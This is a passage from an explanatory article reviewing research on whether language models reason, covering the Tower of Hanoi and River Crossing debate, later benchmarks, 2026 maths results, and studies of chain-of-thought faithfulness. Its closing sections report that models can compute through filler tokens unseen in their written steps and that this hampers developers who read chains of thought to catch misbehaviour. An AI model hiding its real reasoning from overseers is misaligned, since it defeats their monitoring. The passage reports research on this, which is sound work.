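|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 620 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 2,540 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 5,100 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 20,460 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 40,940 | almost 0 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 81,900 | almost 0 | 2% |

Two lists for twelve disks don't fit in the 64,000-token budget. Two lists for eleven disks fit, but leave limited room for thinking. At eight disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing, the two lists use less than a tenth of the budget. Token limits can therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not the collapse that began on smaller ones.

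Lawsen's first version made the limit look much closer to the collapse because it assumed that a model would write out the whole list again after every move, which would reach the limit at seven or eight disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the second version, Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that models cut their answers short to avoid writing too much.

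The evidence for that was a post on X showing one model's output, as the AI writer Sukhareva complained in *On Illusion of Thinking*. Goedecke's experience with DeepSeek-R1 also supports the claim, but a few examples can't show how often it happened.

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised paper in November 2025. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported where the first wrong move came, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. These early errors are a good answer to the claim about token limits, since a list with a wrong move is different from a list that stops too soon. They are less conclusive about models that decline to write the list, because the team filtered out responses that didn't follow the requested format.

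### Small errors add up

Early mistakes could also result from a small, steady error rate. A model that gets 99% of its moves right will make its first error after about 100 moves on average, and has only an 8% chance of completing 255 moves without one. Because the solutions lengthen so fast, such an error rate looks like a sudden collapse on a graph. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, criticised the Apple team for not comparing their results with this baseline.

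The baseline doesn't fit perfectly, though. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, which implies an accuracy of about 99.9% per move. At that rate it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about three times in four, but it failed. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, so compounding errors explain only part of the collapse.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in how a model picks its words was spoiling long answers. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes this randomness. Its accuracy still collapsed, and slightly earlier. With eight disks, it failed every attempt, compared with the 18.2% it solved with normal sampling. This is decent evidence that random word choice wasn't the main cause, at least in one model. Errors could still compound over a long answer, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

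### The impossible river crossings

Lawsen was right that the Apple team scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. The puzzle cannot be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

The revised paper drops these cases. It explains that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs because it then needs a larger boat, which indirectly admits that the original cases were impossible. The paper adds that most models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved. This is a valid point that Sukhareva also made.

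*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable cases. The model had little trouble with two-person boats, which the Apple team had used for three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes about 200 moves.

River Crossing is easy with a four-person boat, however many pairs there are, because two pairs can cross and one can row back repeatedly without anyone being separated from their own agent. The hardest case was much smaller, with five pairs and a three-person boat, the largest group such a boat can carry across. Few sequences of moves work there, so it is hard to recover from a wrong choice. The result undermines the Apple paper's use of puzzle size as a measure of difficulty in River Crossing. It also shows that not all reasoning models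 fail where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

### Solving the puzzles in smaller steps

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the token explanation. They asked Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, then started a new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but Gemini still failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. With ten attempts at each size, the exact success rates are uncertain, but the failure at eight disks didn't depend on having to write one long answer.

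*LEAD*, a March 2026 study by Denys Pushkin of the Swiss university EPFL and Emmanuel Abbé of EPFL and Apple, gives the best picture of what goes wrong. To separate finding a strategy from carrying it out, Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the best strategy for each puzzle. In one set-up, each request showed the model only the current position and asked for the next move and the resulting position.

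In Tower of Hanoi, the errors were rare and spread fairly evenly across the steps. Even with 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made a mistake at most 8% of the time on any given step. Errors like these are easy to fix by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most steps were almost free of errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few of them, so voting usually gave the wrong answer on those steps. On the hardest steps, o4-mini would leave out one red checker when copying a long row of them, and GPT-5.2 would add an extra blue one. The models had the right strategy and often chose the right move, but wrote down the new position incorrectly.

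Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model predict several moves ahead from a few recent positions, then compare the predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves. Each solution used about seven million tokens.

These results support one important point made by the Apple team, that models can fail to carry out a procedure even when they know it and have plenty of room. But not every such failure should be called a failure of reasoning. Miscounting a row of identical letters is a known weakness of the type of neural network behind LLMs, and Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, though they didn't test this. Both OpenAI models also ran at a low reasoning setting, so the study doesn't show their best performance.

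### Should the models have had tools?

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They usually succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The results show that the models could produce the algorithm, but not that they could have discovered it, since the program is probably common in training data.

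Khan and colleagues at Pfizer tested models on River Crossing. Without tools, o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes labeled solvable puzzles impossible. When it could run Python code, it solved that case and eventually one with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first plan for the larger puzzle was wrong, but it tested the plan, found the error and tried another. GPT-4o had the same tools but submitted a wrong answer without detecting the error.

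Shojaee and colleagues defend testing the models without tools by making the same comparison to a maths exam that Marcus made. They are less convincing when they ask how a model that can't reliably follow steps could be expected to write complex code. Writing a short program is a different task from listing 255 moves without an error, and the same models could do the first but not the second. Their extra test on Checker Jumping was meant to answer critics who said the models already knew the Hanoi algorithm, but it is a weak answer because the algorithm it used works by trial and error.

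### Does the collapse persist?

Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who blamed the Apple results on a training quirk, told Quanta Magazine that models "starting with GPT-5.5" no longer have the problem. If he is right, a new model should cope with larger puzzles until it runs out of room. Kambhampati thinks the limit has moved. In his view, the Apple team had found the models' "inference horizon", the point beyond which their training no longer lets them follow the steps. That point seems to be further out in newer models, though unevenly, and he suspects that most of the time they still haven't learned the underlying algorithm. If so, they should still collapse, but on larger puzzles than before.

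Nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of the four Apple puzzles on GPT-5.5 or anything newer. The newest OpenAI model in Pushkin and Abbé's study was GPT-5.2, which is too old to test Bubeck's claim.

The closest evidence comes from other puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) includes tests of leading LLMs on very hard Sudokus, mazes and a third puzzle called Snowflake. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of the 200 puzzles of each type. In October tests with 50 puzzles of each type, GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of the Sudokus and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54%. Each solved every Snowflake puzzle but only 26% of the mazes.

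The April and October tests used different models and samples, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. Still, a rise from zero to more than half in six months is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier, and the maze scores fit Kambhampati's description of uneven progress. The old argument about token limits also applies to some of the new failures, since Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 of the 23 Sudokus it failed. It used about 14,000 tokens on average for the mazes, against 51,000 for the Sudokus, so the limit probably doesn't explain most of its maze failures.

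## What do the papers imply for AI forecasts and for trusting a model's reasoning?

The Apple papers are weak evidence about models released a year or two later because they could not separate the possible causes of the failures they reported. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost track of the Tower of Hanoi because of something all LLMs share, its successors should too. But if the cause was its training, its token budget or the way the prompt asked for the answer, a developer could remove it within months.

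Many short timelines assume that LLMs will speed up AI research itself. According to *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, their ability to do that depends largely on whether they can reason in new domains as people do.

### Sixty years of fundamental limits

Within days of the second paper's release, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (2025) reran part of it and wrote an essay, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. Chan places the paper in a line of claims about neural networks that goes back about 60 years. In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer network can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Marcus later argued that fully connected networks couldn't learn important parts of language, and other critics called LLMs "stochastic parrots". Chan says these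 critics tend to argue that because networks fail on a toy problem or in a simple theoretical case, the impressive things they do in practice must come from memorised examples.

Chan listed these cases from memory, and a list of critics' famous mistakes isn't a fair sample. Minsky and Papert were also right about the limit of single-layer networks. Researchers got round it by adding layers, much as the field later moved away from the fully connected networks that Marcus had criticised. Even a real limit can therefore be of little help in predicting dates, because they depend on how long it takes someone to find a way round it.

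Chan thinks a critique should change a forecast only if it offers a mathematical proof or strong trends across many tasks, addresses the abilities that make people optimistic, such as writing code, and explains why researchers won't be able to remove the limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* meets none of these requirements. Chan is less critical of GSM-NoOp and lists sensitivity to wording among the problems that might turn out to be fundamental. The 2026 rerun has since weakened that example, at least for strong models.

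Chan also found some evidence in the Apple team's favour. Models seemed to do much better at River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used one of the puzzle's usual names, such as "jealous husbands", instead of "actors and agents". That looks like partial recall of a known solution. Chan reports this in a footnote and gives no counts.

### What models have done since

In July 2025, a month after the second paper, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in Quanta Magazine, wrote that even very successful mathematicians might keep such a medal on their CVs for life. Olympiad problems are new each year, but the people who set them already know the solutions.

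In 2026, AI models solved problems that had no known solutions. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's version came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

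These results show that systems built on LLMs can produce new, correct arguments with many steps. A new proof also fits Mirzadeh and colleagues' own definition of logical reasoning, regardless of what went on inside the model. Mirzadeh's remark that an LLM cannot reason beyond its training text is now hard to defend, unless combining known methods in new ways counts as staying within that text.

Marcus's narrower claim, about LLMs on their own, is harder to test. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the models succeed partly because ordinary software often guides them and checks their output. Bubeck told the magazine that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without a proof checker. OpenAI released only a summary of that chain, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. Outsiders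 can check the proof but not Bubeck's account of how the model found it.

A published proof also doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve. In a 2026 trial reported by Nature, the best system, in which ChatGPT's answers were vetted or improved, solved six of ten maths problems. Models have advanced since then, but a list of successes isn't enough to calculate their current success rate.

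The proofs also don't show when AGI will arrive. Kambhampati argues that models have progressed rapidly in maths and code because answers there are either right or wrong, which makes them convenient to train on. If so, models may have progressed less in other domains. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that did well in maths failed to carry the gains into other domains. The study didn't include the models behind the 2026 proofs.

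Forecasters have drawn different conclusions. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, but in November he wrote that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. He gives the speed of progress in maths as a major reason in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Later that month, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Part of the gap between 2030 and 2040 may exist because full automation is a higher bar than matching experts.

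### Right once or right every time

*GSM-Symbolic* recommended reporting a distribution of scores over many versions of a problem instead of a single score. Two years later, a Google team used a similar idea in a test called *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) and cited *GSM-Symbolic* as earlier work. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

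The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The top score on this stricter measure was 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes that score to GPT-6.2 Astra.

A fall of this kind is partly arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are unrelated, it gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter score therefore describes the same errors, rather than a separate defect, in the form that matters to someone who wants to leave a model running unattended. It also counts failures family by family, whereas the spread of GSM-Symbolic's exam scores can't show whether a model keeps failing the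 same problems.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had answered it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is not a random sample of easy questions. It shows that models still make elementary mistakes, but not how often an ordinary user will see them.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. GSM-Symbolic contained no pictures, so Mirzadeh's team never tested for most of these errors. People's advantage over models has shrunk on text. The makers of SimpleBench, a set of trick questions in text, have crossed out the statement on their website that people outperform every model they tested. Their human average of 83.7% came from only nine people.

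### Does the method carry over?

A correct answer doesn't establish whether the model's method would work on new cases or whether its chain of thought shows how it reached the answer. A user could have good evidence on one of these questions and none on the other.

Mitchell's group studied how models solve abstract puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). It tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 puzzles in ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when the grids were written as numbers. People, who saw pictures, solved 73.0%.

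The models also had to state their rule in words, and the researchers judged by hand whether it captured the intended idea. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the arbitrary code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the middle colour. Claude got it right, but its stated rule was to pick out the rarest colours and take the one with the second-lowest code.

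Accuracy overstated what the models had grasped from numbers. Their rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, although the comparison is a little unfair, because a solver who receives digits has some reason to look for patterns in them. The rules were a reasonable guide to what the models did, since more than 90% of the answers the team examined matched the stated rule. With pictures and no tools, accuracy understated what the models had grasped, because a substantial share of their rules were the intended ones even though o3's accuracy fell to between 5% and 7%.

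*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer open models, used 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If errors had been spread at random, a model with 63.5% accuracy would have solved all ten on about 1% of puzzles (0.635¹⁰). The successes must cluster, which suggests that the model found a reliable rule for only some puzzles.

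Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar representations even when their rules differed a lot. This is evidence of some real abstraction, though the representations grouped puzzles more by operation than by the concepts the test's designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside".

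### Do the written steps show how the model got there?

Kambhampati calls chains of thought "mumblings", and his group set out its position in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). The group's best-known evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), for which it trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes.

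One model was trained on 500,000 mazes, each with its solution and a correct record of the steps a search algorithm took to find it. Another was trained on the same mazes and solutions, but each was paired with the search record from a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on correct records solved 79.9%, the one trained on irrelevant records solved 83.3%, and one trained without any records solved 10.0%. A second pair of models, tested on an unfamiliar type of maze, solved 62.1% after training on correct records and 95.4% after training on irrelevant ones.

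The intermediate text helped a great deal even when its content was wrong for the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from a consistent pattern, regardless of its meaning. These were tiny models trained only on mazes, although the team reports largely similar results from fine-tuning an ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model.

The study is also relevant to the Apple team's finding that thinking effort decreased on the largest puzzles. On familiar mazes, the model wrote longer records for harder problems, and the rank correlation between the length of its record and the length of the real search was 0.98. On an unfamiliar type, the correlation was 0.02. Token count may therefore be a poor measure of effort on problems unlike those in training.

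Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the words of a model's reasoning with dots. They trained a very small model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero under a special kind of addition. The model failed when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100% accuracy when it could first produce a row of dots. It needed special training to use the dots, and commercial models of the time did not benefit from them.

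By 2026, larger models could use filler text to work out answers without being trained to do so. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or other filler between a question and its answer, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. The team could recover the intermediate values from the model's internal activity in 82% to 94% of cases, so someone with access to the model's internals could see computation that the text didn't show. When the model wrote its steps out instead, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it down, so on that task the written steps matched the computation.

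Dots can't replace every chain of thought. They let a model do many small calculations in parallel, but Pfau and colleagues explain that they don't let it solve problems that need a long sequence of dependent steps. For those, a model has to write down intermediate results that it can use later.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of individual steps in ordinary chains of thought. The researchers slightly changed the numbers in a step and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the size of the two shifts. They call a step "decorative" if the average is no more than 0.005, or half a percentage point.

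On a set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with nearly 30% for the larger Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it. A low score doesn't prove that a step was unused, because another step may contain the same information, or the model may have detected that the altered number was wrong.

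These findings weaken Mirzadeh's message to Marcus, which relied on how the chains of thought looked. They equally weaken Bubeck's claim that, in the unit distance proof, "the model is reasoning like a human would". Supporting either interpretation would require testing whether the steps affect the answer. The same uncertainty is a practical problem for developers who read chains of thought to catch a model misbehaving.

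### Right for the wrong reasons

Mitchell worries that a model may be right for the wrong reasons, which makes it hard to know when to trust it. She told Quanta Magazine that how much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Nobody knows which statistical associations Google's protein structure program, AlphaFold, uses, but they seem to work. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do, since the aim is to solve important problems and speed up research.

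Bubeck's answer mostly works for mathematics, because the results can be checked. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem is true whether the model reached it by insight, recall or luck, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. A model that fails 99 times and succeeds once can be very useful to a mathematician, because the checker rejects the failed proofs.

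But Lean checks only the finished proof. It doesn't test whether the model's method will work on another theorem, or whether the chain of thought describes how the model found this proof. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis has no such checker, and must rely on the model's record with similar patients or on the reasons it gives.
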